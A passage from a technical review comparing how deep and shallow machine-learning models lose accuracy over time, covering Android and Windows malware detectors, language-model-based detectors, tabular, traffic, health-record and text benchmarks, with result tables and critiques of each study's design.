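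One possible cause is how networks handle features that are absent from the training data. If no training app has a certain feature, its weights in the first layer keep their random starting values, which add noise to the hidden units when later apps do have the feature. An SVM leaves such a weight at zero, and a tree never tests the feature. The feature list in *LAMDA* appears to draw on apps from all years, so it probably contains many such features, especially in its longest version. Setting the weights of unseen features to zero and rerunning the test would show how much this matters.

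The labels also affect the ranking. In another experiment, *LAMDA* restricts the malware to apps that exactly four antivirus programs flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. Averaged over these ten versions, the network's F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.14, the SVM's from 0.76 to 0.12, and XGBoost's from 0.81 to 0.20. XGBoost had the largest drop in the main results but has the highest F1 in the late period here.

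### The older API Graph data

*LAMDA* repeats its main test on API Graph, with training apps from 2012. The starting score comes from 2013, when the models were already up to a year old, and the late score from 2015 to 2018.

| Model | F1 2013 | F1 2015–18 | Drop | ROC-AUC 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85.8 | 63.9 | 21.9 | 87.1 |
| LightGBM | 86.0 | 68.2 | 17.8 | 95.7 |
| Linear SVM | 82.0 | 66.2 | 15.8 | 93.4 |
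| XGBoost | 80.3 | 54.9 | 25.4 | 83.4 |

The network's F1 starts almost 4 points above the SVM's and ends more than 2 points below it. This reverses the 2019 pattern, in which the network trailed at first and led later. The early lead agrees with the one-year tests on the same data, where DeepDrebin was usually slightly ahead of Drebin in its first year. On API Graph, the network's advantage seems to appear early and then fade. Its late ranking is also worse than the SVM's, with a ROC-AUC 6 points lower.

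*LAMDA* has a second, slightly different set of results for this dataset, in which the network falls from 85.4 to 62.8 and the SVM from 80.8 to 63.6. The network still loses more, but the final gap shrinks to less than a point. Retraining alone also changed the network's F1 on the 2014 test apps, which was 66.6 ± 3.2 over repeated runs, while the SVM's didn't vary. Much of this literature reports a difference of 1 to 3 points between one trained network and one SVM, which could come from the network's random starting weights.

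### Six models on the same apps

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on 858,859 apps from the same archive and nearly the same years as *LAMDA*. Each app has three sets of features. Static features, like Drebin's, come from its files; dynamic features record what it does when it runs; and graph features describe which parts of its code call which others. The models were trained on apps from 2013, and the starting score comes from 2014.

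The deep models include an ordinary neural network, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and DetectBERT, a malware detector based on transformers. These are the results with static features.

| Model | F1 2014 | F1 2016–17 | F1 2018–25 | Drop | ROC-AUC 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.6 | 43.1 | 28.2 | 62.4 | 81.2 |
| Transformer | 88.5 | 39.5 | 28.9 | 59.6 | 82.4 |
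| DetectBERT | 89.6 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 54.8 | 80.9 |
| Linear SVM | 90.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 79.8 |
| LightGBM | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 55.9 | 84.0 |
| XGBoost | 91.5 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 85.3 |

Deep models have both the smallest and the largest drops, and shallow models are in between. The ordinary network starts level with the SVM but finishes 5 points lower, although in *LAMDA* it finished nearly 6 points higher. The late scores again vary widely between years, with standard deviations of 17 to 24 points, so the exact order of the six models is uncertain. But the table gives no evidence that hidden layers in general slow decay.

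The opposite results are surprising because the two benchmarks come from overlapping teams that label apps by the same rule. Kamol and colleagues trained on one year instead of two, and kept only apps for which they could extract all three kinds of features. They also chose the static features from 2013 apps alone, so their network should not have faced features that were absent from its training data. It still did worse against the SVM, so random weights can't explain everything. Any of these differences, or the design of the networks, might have changed the ranking.

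With dynamic features, the network has the highest late F1 of the three classifiers, at 32.2, against 29.1 for the SVM and 25.3 for LightGBM. But it did not decay more slowly than the SVM. The network lost 51 points from a starting F1 of 82.9, and the SVM lost 48 from 76.9. LightGBM started highest, at 85.2, and lost 60 points.

The boosted trees do better than the network and the SVM with graph features. LightGBM falls from 91.5 to 29.8 and XGBoost from 92.1 to 27.1, while the network falls from 82.1 to 15.4 and the SVM from 86.2 to 13.7. DetectBERT scored zero with these features even in 2014, and its ROC-AUC of 50 was no better than guessing. Because it never learned the task, its results can't show anything about ageing, and its later F1 of 10.6 shouldn't count as an improvement over time.

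### Windows malware

Long-term tests are harder to build for Windows than for Android because Windows has no central app market to supply dates, and copyright makes benign programs difficult to collect and share. Maillet and Marais (2023) worked around this in *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* by combining three sources. They trained a network on 700,000 programs from EMBER, a public dataset from 2017 and 2018. They tested it on BODMAS, a dataset from 2019 and 2020, and on 78,000 malicious files uploaded to the MalwareBazaar website between 2020 and 2023.

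Their basic network reached an F1 of 91.3% on BODMAS but caught only 36.4% of the MalwareBazaar files. Time alone does not explain the drop. MalwareBazaar accepts files from anyone, so its malware may differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to age.

Maillet and Marais raised the share of MalwareBazaar files caught to 51.6% by changing the training. They used fewer features, checked the network during training against the most recent EMBER programs, and altered the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that missed malware counted five times as much as before. With the other settings fixed, the change to the loss raised detection on MalwareBazaar from 37% to 49%, but it also nearly doubled the false-alarm rate on BODMAS, from 6.9% to 13.5%. Lowering the threshold has much the same effect. MalwareBazaar contains no benign files, so researchers can't use it to measure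 how many false alarms would come with the extra detections.

The experiment shows that a network can lose most of its ability to catch new Windows malware within a few years. It included no SVM or tree model for comparison, while the Windows tests in Kan and colleagues' extended study included only tree-based models. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because they come from different programs and periods. EMBER's format would make a proper comparison straightforward, since it describes each program by the same 2,381 numbers whichever model is used.

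### Detectors built on language models

Some newer detectors use a general language model to judge an app instead of training a classifier on labelled malware. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs each app for two minutes on a simulated phone. Separate language-model agents examine the app's screenshots, interface changes and calls to the operating system. Another agent reads their reports and decides whether the app is malware. The idea is that malware's aims, such as extortion or sending paid text messages, change more slowly than the code that achieves them.

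Zeng and colleagues tested the language-model detector on apps from 2017 to 2021. For comparison, they trained several conventional detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016, including CL-Malware, which comes from the same earlier work as HCC. CL-Malware's accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. The language-model detector stayed between roughly 87% and 92% throughout and scored about 90.7% in 2021.

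The overall scores are less clear. Over the five years, the language-model detector had higher accuracy than CL-Malware (89.2% against 84.9%) but a lower F1 (79.6% against 85.1%). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that malware made up about 25% of the language-model detector's test set and 50% of CL-Malware's, so the two were apparently tested on different mixes of apps. If the language-model detector kept the same error rates on a set that was half malware, its accuracy and F1 would both be about 87%, slightly better than CL-Malware's. The yearly comparison may have the same problem, though only a very large difference in the mix could explain the 29-point gap in 2021.

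The detectors also use different information. On another dataset, Zeng and colleagues found that interface evidence alone gave 86% accuracy, while operating-system calls alone gave 70%. Drebin and related detectors don't use the interface. A conventional classifier might also decay less over time if it had that information, so the flat curve can't be credited to the language model alone.

The more serious problem is how recent the language models' training data may be. The main test used MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1, both released years after 2021. Zeng and colleagues give no training dates for them, but the models' training text could easily include security reports on the malware families of 2017 to 2021, and perhaps on individual apps in the test. Unlike CL-Malware, which had to classify apps newer than its training data, the language models were classifying apps from years before their release.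 One would expect a flat curve in that case, because none of the test years is new to the models.

This doesn't show that the language models memorised the answers, because they may be detecting deceptive behaviour that would look suspicious in any year. Distinguishing the two would require testing the models on apps that first appeared after their training data ended, with a conventional detector trained on apps up to the same date for comparison.

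## Do deep models decay more slowly outside malware detection?

A language model has more layers than a small network like DeepDrebin, and it has also been pretrained, meaning that it learned from a very large body of data before being given its task. People often merge two claims about time decay that need separate evidence. One is that hidden layers slow decay when a deep and a shallow model learn from the same examples and features. The other is that pretraining on much more data slows decay, whatever kind of model makes the final decision.

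Research on business tables, industrial measurements and network traffic mostly bears on depth. Research on health records and text mostly bears on pretraining.

### Business tables

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight datasets from public competitions and a large technology company. Each is a table with a row for each example, such as a customer or an order, and a column for each of its 98 to 1,026 features. Three are classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, and use ROC-AUC. The other five involve predicting a number, such as how long a restaurant will take to cook an order. They use root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake, so lower is better.

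Rubachev and colleagues split each dataset in two ways. They first put the rows in order of time and cut them into a training set, a later validation set and a still later test set. The validation set is for choosing a model's settings and deciding when to stop training. They slid these three sets along the data to get three time-based splits. They then shuffled the rows and made three random splits with the same set sizes. On every split they trained four kinds of model from 15 random starting points, and they averaged each model's 45 results for each way of splitting.

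The four models were XGBoost, a plain neural network, MLP-PLR and TabR. MLP-PLR is a network that first expands each numerical feature into a learned list of numbers. TabR is a network that looks up training rows with similar latent representations and uses their labels to make its prediction.

XGBoost's lead over the ordinary networks was smaller under time-based splits on six of the eight datasets, most clearly against MLP-PLR. However, XGBoost can lose more performance than a network and still be the better choice.

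TabR, by contrast, did well on random splits, where it beat the plain network on two datasets and XGBoost on weather prediction, but retrieval did poorly overall when the test data came from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that old rows are a poor guide to new ones. TabR is also a deep model, so this experiment doesn't show that deep models in general lose less.

The comparison also trains a separate model for each split instead of following one model as it ages. The random-split model trains on rows from the same weeks as its test rows, and Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be particularly good at exploiting this. If so, part of the drop in their lead comes from inflated scores on random splits rather than from faster decay.

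On the benchmark's standard time-based split, which compares many more models, boosted trees remain near the top. XGBoost has an average rank of 2.9 (1 is best), against 3.8 for MLP-PLR, 5.0 for the plain network, 6.0 for TabR and 8.8 for a linear model. Averaging several MLP-PLR networks improves their rank to 2.4. The linear model's last place is weak evidence that depth helps, because the trees also have no hidden layers.

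Rubachev and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of the plain network, using the most recent 20% of the training rows. This might have helped if the hidden layers had learned lasting features and only the last layer was out of date, but it brought no overall improvement. The test is weak because the network had already trained on those rows and the retraining used no data from the test period.

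### How much depends on the validation data

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same eight datasets and changed only how the data before the test period were divided. In the original time-based split, the newest of these data go to validation. This causes two problems, which Cai and Ye call training lag and validation bias. Training lag means that the model never trains on the rows closest to the test period. Validation bias means that the validation rows are closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, so they understate the drift in the test period.

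They measured each cost separately with three networks: MLP-PLR, the retrieval-based ModernNCA and TabM, which imitates a group of networks inside one.

1. For training lag, they kept the validation and test sets the same and moved the training set closer to the test period. Scores improved by 1.62% on average, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA.
2. For validation bias, they kept the training and test sets the same and changed the validation set, so that its distance from the training data was closer to that of the test set. Scores improved by 0.59%.
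3. They then took the validation set from the other side of the training data in time, with the lag and the bias unchanged. Scores fell by 0.91%, which is less than the gain from removing the lag.

Based on these results, they propose training on the newest data and validating on the oldest, with a gap between the two similar to the gap between training and test data. This assumes that drift looks much the same backwards in time as forwards. That assumption fails on the housing and shopping datasets, where the number of rows varies a lot over time.

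The table shows how much each model gained over the original split, first from choosing validation rows at random and then from the proposed split. A gain is a percentage rise in ROC-AUC or fall in error, averaged over the eight datasets. Ranks are out of 11 models.

| Model | Random validation | Proposed split | Average rank, proposed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +4.30% | +3.50% | 8.0 |
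| MLP-PLR | +0.73% | +0.75% | 5.8 |
| TabR | +2.00% | +2.20% | 8.1 |
| ModernNCA | +2.53% | +2.49% | 4.9 |
| TabM | +1.51% | +1.25% | 4.0 |
| XGBoost | +1.79% | +2.06% | 3.4 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | +2.09% | +2.37% | 2.1 |
| LightGBM | +1.73% | +2.14% | 4.4 |

Random validation works about as well on average as the proposed split, but its results vary much more. It raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154%, while the proposed split raised it by 17%.

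Boosted trees gained about as much from the new split as most of the networks did, although Cai and Ye present their work as a study of the limits of deep models. The plain network gained more, but this is misleading because nearly 60% of its gain comes from the loan dataset, where its ROC-AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55 (guessing scores 0.5). In Rubachev and colleagues' tests, the same kind of network scored 0.85 on that dataset. Cai and Ye had simplified how the models receive numerical features, and this mattered far more than any difference in ageing.

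The choice of validation data can also reverse a ranking. On the housing data, TabM had a slightly lower error than XGBoost under the original split (0.2465 against 0.2475), but XGBoost had the lower error under the proposed split (0.2262 against 0.2306). The test period was the same, so when deep and shallow models are this close, a comparison that uses only one way of choosing validation data can't show which is better.

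Cai and Ye also looked at the hidden layers. They averaged the rows from each date and measured how far apart the averages for different dates were. In the raw insurance data, this distance showed a slow trend along with yearly and weekly cycles. In the plain network's latent representation, little remained except a difference between weekdays and weekends. Cai and Ye regard this as a harmful loss of information. But long-lasting features would also make the representation look the same from one year to the next, so the loss isn't bad in itself.

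Their stronger evidence is that giving the network the date helps. They encoded each timestamp as yearly, monthly, weekly and daily waves, plus an optional trend. The plain network improved by 1.31%, but ModernNCA improved by only 0.30% and MLP-PLR by 0.01%, so some networks apparently lose very little without the date.

### Industrial measurements

Two earlier studies measured decay over longer periods. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital facilities, and the temperature and humidity in one city. They tested ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on each dataset. All four models had the same data and features, so the study directly compares model types.

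For each pair of model and dataset, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments. They picked a random date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days $dT$ later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

$$E_{\mathrm{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}$$

MSE is mean squared error, so a value of 2 means the error has doubled. Varying the training dates also makes the results depend less on which dates happened to be chosen.

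Performance got worse over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. On one dataset, the neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error grew explosively, while ridge regression remained stable throughout. A deep model can therefore decay much more than a linear one on the same data, but this is only one example, and Vela and colleagues do not rank the four models overall.

Ranking models by relative error could be misleading anyway. A model whose error rises from 1 to 2 scores 2, and one whose error rises from 4 to 5 scores 1.25, although both errors rose by 1 and the first model is still far more accurate. Predicting numbers also brings a problem that classifiers don't have. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a stock price above the highest one it has seen. If the price keeps rising, the forest will fail for a reason that has little to do with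 how long its features stay useful.

### Ten years of network traffic

Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) compared anomaly detectors in *AnoShift*. These detectors learn what normal data look like and give a high score to anything unusual. The data are records of traffic to decoy computers at Kyoto University, with 14 features per connection. They trained the detectors on data from 2006–2010 and tested them on data from the same years, from 2011–2013 and from 2014–2015. The figures are ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over the years in each period.

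| Detector | Type | 2006–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Classical | 76.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
| Isolation Forest | Classical | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| ECOD | Classical | 84.8 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| COPOD | Classical | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| Local Outlier Factor | Classical | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| SO-GAAL | Deep | 50.5 | 54.6 | 49.4 |
| deepSVDD | Deep | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
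| Autoencoder | Deep | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| LUNAR | Deep | 85.8 | 49.0 | 28.2 |
| Contrastive learning | Deep | 84.9 | 52.3 | 22.5 |
| BERT | Deep | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |

Whether deep models decay more slowly depends on the detector. In 2011–2013, deepSVDD and BERT were the two best detectors, deep or classical, but three other deep detectors had fallen to about chance or below. SO-GAAL scored at chance from the start, so its flat scores aren't evidence of durability. Without it, the deep detectors average 86, 64 and 27 over the three periods, compared with 85, 65 and 42 for the classical ones.

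None of the detectors would have been usable on the 2014–2015 data, although the last column appears to clearly favor classical methods. A ROC-AUC below 50 means that a detector tends to rate attacks as more normal than legitimate traffic. Most of the deep detectors did this, while COPOD scored best because it could no longer tell the two apart.

Dragoi and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to changes in the data. The share of DNS traffic (internet address lookups) rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. In the last two years, normal traffic was very different from that of the training years, and attacks resembled the old normal traffic. A detector that has learned the old normal pattern well will therefore mistake new normal traffic for attacks and attacks for normal traffic, so the deep detectors' lower scores don't necessarily mean that they learned less.

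The BERT in this table has the same name and general design as a well-known pretrained language model, but it is a small network of about 340,000 parameters with no pretraining. Its results therefore aren't evidence for or against pretraining.

### Pretraining on health records

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested pretraining on electronic health records from Stanford's hospitals. They predicted four outcomes for adult inpatients: death during the stay, a stay of at least a week, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days.

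The baseline was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features that record which diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures a patient had in various periods before the prediction. To build the alternative, Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict the next day's medical codes in a patient's record from those of earlier days. They then froze the network, used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers. Both approaches end with the same kind of shallow classifier, so the comparison is between two sets of features. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees gave similar results.

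The classifiers were trained on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested on admissions up to 2021. For long stays, ROC-AUC fell by an average of 1.3% with the pretrained features and 4.5% with the counts. For intensive care, it had fallen by 3.3% with the pretrained features and 8.0% with the counts by 2017–2021. For readmission, it fell more with the pretrained features (7.3%) than with the counts (4.4%). Results for calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates, were also mixed.

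The two sets of features differed in more than pretraining. The network also received the broader categories to which each medical code belongs, so a code for earwax in both ears also counted as earwax and as an ear disorder. Broad categories may stay in use longer than specific codes, and one could add them to a table of counts without any network.

In a second comparison, Guo and colleagues trained networks of the same design from scratch on each task. The pretrained version discriminated between patients as well or better on every task, although its calibration was worse on two tasks in the last period. This comparison separates pretraining from depth more cleanly than the first because both versions are deep. Its results therefore support the claim about pretraining but not the one about depth.

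Guo and colleagues also enlarged the pretraining set from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million, and the transformer version kept improving. They point out that the larger sets also include more recent years. The smallest ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, with the final test in 2020–2021. Some of the gain may therefore come from newer data rather than more data.

Later work has mostly taken up other questions about these models. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) says earlier research has demonstrated improved robustness over time, but that claim is too general given the readmission result. A successor to the Stanford network has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (2026) compares general-purpose language models mainly with this successor,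 but still describes count-based models as strong baselines.

### Text

*Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) compared three shallow text classifiers, including a linear SVM, with three kinds of neural network. The tasks were to tell support from opposition in tweets about gender equality (2014 to 2019), positive from negative general tweets (2013 to 2020), and five-star from one-star Amazon book reviews (2000 to 2018).

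They trained a separate model on each year, tested it on every year, and averaged the F1 scores of all pairs with the same gap. With data from 2014 to 2019, for example, a gap of two years covers four pairs, from 2014–2016 to 2017–2019, and a gap of five years covers only one. Each year had the same number of texts and the same mix of labels, so changes in the share of each class can't distort the scores as they do in some malware benchmarks.

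One of the networks had the best scores overall, but its performance fell much like that of the other models. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference. On the gender-equality tweets, even the best pretrained language model lost more than 10% over five years. The drop was smaller on general tweets, and on book reviews scores held steady or rose slightly on data from later years.

Vocabulary explains part of this. Alkhalifa and colleagues divided the number of words that appear in both the training and test years by the number that appear only in the test year. This ratio correlated with their best model's performance (0.49 to 0.58). Book reviewers used a smaller vocabulary in later years, so the later reviews contained fewer unfamiliar words.

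Alkhalifa and colleagues conclude that pretrained word representations matter more for durability than the classifier that uses them. Their design doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the shallow models used word frequencies and the networks used pretrained representations. The networks declined about as much as the shallow models despite two possible advantages, depth and pretraining.

The pretrained models may also have had an unfair advantage. BERT learned partly from the 2018 version of Wikipedia, so a classifier built on it with labels only from 2014 could draw on text written years after those labels when classifying tweets from 2018. Malware detectors built on language models raise the same problem, though Guo and colleagues avoided it in their main test, where the pretraining data also ended in 2012.

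Newer results from LongEval, a yearly competition on how systems perform over time, don't add evidence about classifiers. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teams, but both of that year's tasks were about search, one on web pages and the other on scientific articles.

### Where the domains agree and differ

The table shows which studies can isolate the effect of depth. "Same features" means the deep and shallow models received the same information, even if they encoded it differently.

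| Study | Same training data | Same features | Result for deep models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubachev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Ordinary networks lose less than XGBoost; retrieval does poorly |
| Cai and Ye | Yes | Yes | Ranking varies with the validation data |
| Vela and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No overall ranking; one network fails where a linear model holds |
| Dragoi and colleagues | Mostly; two detectors used 5% | Yes | Both the best and the worst in 2011–13 |
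| Guo and colleagues | No, extra patients in pretraining | No | Pretrained features last longer on two tasks, less long on one |
| Alkhalifa and colleagues | Same labelled texts | No | Similar decline |

In the four studies that hold the features fixed, the speed of decay varies at least as much among networks as between networks and shallow models. This agrees with the malware benchmarks, where deep models had both the smallest and the largest drops. The only sign of a general advantage for ordinary networks is the narrowing gap in business tables, and that comes from comparing separately trained models rather than tracking one model over time.

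The evidence for pretraining is better but narrower. It comes mainly from one hospital system, where the benefit reversed on one of the four tasks. It also doesn't apply to DeepDrebin, which was not pretrained.

The domains differ most in how much decay there is to prevent. Book reviews changed little in ways that hurt classifiers, so no model could show much of an advantage. In the Kyoto traffic, normal activity changed so much that every detector failed. Differences between models are easiest to see between these extremes, as in the hospital data, where the old patterns still held for most patients but had weakened enough for one set of features to remain useful longer than another.

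## Can the difference be explained without looking inside the network?

The main evidence that hidden layers slow decay is still the 2019 result, in which DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin 0.58 with the same features. But the gap could have a more ordinary explanation. DeepDrebin might flag more apps, or it might have been more accurate from the start. It might rely less heavily on a few features, which a linear model could also do. The gap might also be due to chance. These explanations should be tested before crediting the hidden layers, and this can be done without knowing what those layers learned.

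### Flagging more apps

How readily a classifier flags apps depends partly on the share of malware in its training data. If $\pi$ is that share, the odds that an app with vector $x$ is malware are

$$\frac{P(\text{malware}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{malware})}{P(x\mid\text{benign})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Raising $\pi$ from 10% to 25% triples the last factor, from 1/9 to 1/3. An app that had a 25% chance of being malware under the old mix has a 50% chance under the new one, which meets the usual decision threshold. For a classifier that estimated these chances perfectly, training on more malware would have the same effect as lowering that threshold. The equivalence is less exact for real classifiers, and a new mix can also change the direction of an SVM's boundary.

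Pendlebury and colleagues used this effect to tune their models. They trained on the first eight months of 2014 and kept the last four for validation. They removed benign apps in steps, preferring to keep those near the boundary, until malware made up as much as half of the training set. At each step they retrained the model and computed its AUT on the validation months. Without using the test data, they chose the malware share that gave the best AUT with at most 10% of apps misclassified, and applied it to the whole training year.

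Kan and colleagues repeated the procedure in the extended study but let the share go above 50%. The table gives results for 2015 and 2016, and the rows at 10% show the untuned models.

| Study | Model | Malware in training | AUT of F1 | False alarms | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Drebin | 10% | 0.58 | 965 | 3,851 |
| 2019 | Drebin | 25% (tuned) | 0.62 | 2,156 | 2,815 |
| 2019 | Drebin | 50% | 0.64 | 3,728 | 1,793 |
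| 2019 | DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.64 | 968 | 3,291 |
| 2019 | DeepDrebin | 25% (tuned) | 0.65 | 2,284 | 2,346 |
| Extended | Drebin | 10% | 0.61 | 596 | 3,716 |
| Extended | Drebin | 55% (tuned) | 0.64 | 2,970 | 2,113 |
| Extended | DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.64 | 989 | 3,292 |
| Extended | DeepDrebin | 20% (tuned) | 0.68 | 1,494 | 2,605 |

If the network led only because it flagged more apps, tuning both models should remove the lead. In 2019, tuning halved the lead, from 0.06 to 0.03. The remaining lead is hard to explain by the threshold, because the tuned network caught 469 more malicious apps than tuned Drebin with 128 more false alarms. Judging by Drebin's other settings, it would have caught only about 100 more malicious apps with another 128 false alarms.

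Drebin came even closer to the tuned network when half of its training apps were malware, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.65. But results from the validation months favored 25% malware, so one would know to pick 50% only after seeing the test results. There is also no matching figure for a network trained on 50% malware.

In the extended study, tuning didn't close the gap. The untuned models scored 0.61 and 0.64 over 24 months, and the tuned ones 0.64 and 0.68. Another table in the paper gives 0.645 and 0.667 for the tuned models, which would make the gap 0.02 instead of 0.04. Rounding can't turn 0.667 into 0.68, so the two scores probably come from different training runs of the network.

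Tuning also changes the four-year result. Without it, the two models were almost level over 48 months, at 0.496 for Drebin and 0.489 for the network. With it, the network leads by 0.534 to 0.505, but this may be because Drebin was poorly tuned. The procedure set the malware share for Drebin at 25% in 2019 and 55% in the extended study, although the training apps were almost certainly the same. At 55%, Drebin raised about 9,100 false alarms in 2017 and 2018, against 2,600 without tuning. A share that suited the end of 2014 may have been a poor choice for 2018. A cleaner comparison would hold both models to the same number of false alarms in each period and count the malware each one catches.

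Measures that don't depend on a single threshold also show decay. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* measures the area under a linear SVM's ROC curve on the 2019 data, up to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the range an operator would care about. That area also shrinks quickly, so even the best threshold wouldn't restore the SVM's original performance. In *LAMDA*, the network's lead was clearer in ROC-AUC than in F1. If its advantage came only from the threshold, one would expect the opposite.

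### Relying on a few features

Pendlebury and colleagues also suggested that Drebin puts too much weight on a few features, which then go out of date. For example, two linear models, both with a constant of −1, could score a type of malware that has six features. The first model gives one feature a weight of 3 and the other five 0.2 each. The second gives each of the six a weight of 2/3. Both sets of weights add up to 4, so both models give the original malware a score of 3.

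| Change in the malware | One heavy weight | Six equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| The first feature disappears | 0 | 2.33 |
| Four of the other features disappear | 2.2 | 0.33 |

Spreading the weight evenly across features helps a lot if the dominant feature is lost first, but does harm if the minor features are lost and the dominant one remains. If every feature has the same chance $s$ of surviving, the average score is $4s - 1$ for both models. Spreading the weight therefore protects the average score only when heavily weighted features are lost faster than the rest.

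It can still change when the failures come. Suppose each feature survives or disappears independently, and a score of zero or more counts as malware, as it does in Drebin. The first model then catches almost nothing without its main feature, while the second needs any two of the six. These are the shares of malware that each would catch:

| Chance that each feature survives | One heavy weight | Six equal weights |
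|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 52% | 89% |
| 20% | 20% | 34% |

As survival falls from 80% to 50%, the first model loses 35 points and the second, which has even weights, loses only 11. Between 50% and 20%, the first loses 32 and the second loses 55, so having even weights delays the fall and then makes it steeper.

The real models behaved somewhat like this in the extended study. Drebin lost more F1 than the network between early 2015 and early 2016, but over the following year the network lost 36 points and Drebin only 19. Spreading reliance over more features could alone explain both the network's early lead and its later collapse, even if those features don't last longer. But an invented example is easy to fit to a curve, and nobody has measured how widely this network spreads its reliance.

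The study that Pendlebury and colleagues cite for this explanation doesn't show that the problem is limited to linear models. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* compares a linear SVM with two nonlinear models, a random forest and an SVM with a curved boundary. For each app, it multiplies every feature's value by the slope of the model's score with respect to that feature, then scales the results so that their absolute values add to 100%. Absent features get zero. For a linear model, the result is each present feature's share of the total weight.

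All three models relied on very few features, and mostly on the same ones. For one benign app, the permission to send text messages accounted for 27% of the linear SVM's result and 26% of the random forest's. But for an app from the Plankton malware family, no feature accounted for more than about 3% in either model. Because a forest has no slopes, the researchers trained a curved SVM to imitate it and analysed the imitation, which may partly explain why the results for the forest and the curved SVM were similar.

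The study attributes the similarity more to the training data than to the type of model. If that's right, a neural network trained on the same apps might well rely on the same few features. It included no network and split its apps at random rather than by date, so it can't show whether reliance on a few features causes decay.

### A linear model that decays more slowly

*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* measures how much each feature contributes to the SVM's decay. The average score of malware in month $t$ is the constant plus each weight multiplied by the share of malware that has the feature. The rate at which this average changes is therefore

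$$\frac{d}{dt}E[f(x)\mid \text{malware}, t] \approx \sum_j w_j m_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $m_j$ is the slope of a straight line through that feature's monthly frequency in malware. A large negative product means that the feature is pulling malware towards the benign side. This can happen because a suspicious feature is disappearing from malware, or because a feature that the SVM associates with benign apps is becoming more common in it.

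Roughly 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the decay. These are four of the worst, with their weights and monthly trends:

| Feature | Weight | Change per month | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens for newly installed apps | 0.703 | −0.032 | −0.022 |
| Contains a link to Google's home page | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.021 |
| Listens for the user unlocking the phone | 0.803 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
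| Contains a screen named "feiwoone" | 1.142 | −0.009 | −0.010 |

The link to Google does about twice as much damage as the "feiwoone" screen, although its weight is well under half as large. It does this damage by becoming more common, so malware losing its telltale features can't be the whole explanation. The damage a feature does depends on how fast it changes as well as on its weight.

The paper then uses these products to train SVM-CB, a linear SVM "with custom bounds". It picks the 100 features with the most negative products and keeps the absolute values of their weights below 0.8 in a loose version and 0.2 in a tight one, leaving all other weights unbounded. The trends come from the training year, so the method doesn't require information about which features will change later.

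The plain SVM caught 76.4% of malware at the start of the test, 28.8% in month 16 and 45.3% in month 21. The tight version started below 70% but mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, before dropping to 35.8% in month 22. The loose version fell from 69.4% to 43.2% by the same month. The plain SVM at first had the largest area under the ROC curve up to a 5% false alarm rate, but it fell behind both bounded versions at around month 10.

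A linear model can therefore trade some early performance for slower decay, so depth isn't necessary for that. DeepDrebin also started behind Drebin on these apps, and in the extended study it moved ahead in the quarter that began in month 10. Perhaps the network gave those 100 features less influence than the SVM did. Deleting the same features and retraining both models would test this. If the network's lead disappeared, reliance on unstable features would be a good explanation for it. Otherwise, the lead would need another explanation.

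However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because SVM-CB is also trained differently from the plain SVM. Its training starts with every weight at zero, takes 2,000 small steps and has no separate penalty on large weights, while the plain SVM uses the standard method. Stopping after a fixed number of small steps can keep all the weights modest, which might slow decay by itself. The bounds probably slow decay too, since the two bounded versions share the same training and the one with tighter bounds had the flatter curve. But the experiment lacks a control trained the same way without bounds. There is also no AUT for SVM-CB, so we can't tell whether it matches DeepDrebin overall.

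### Starting ahead

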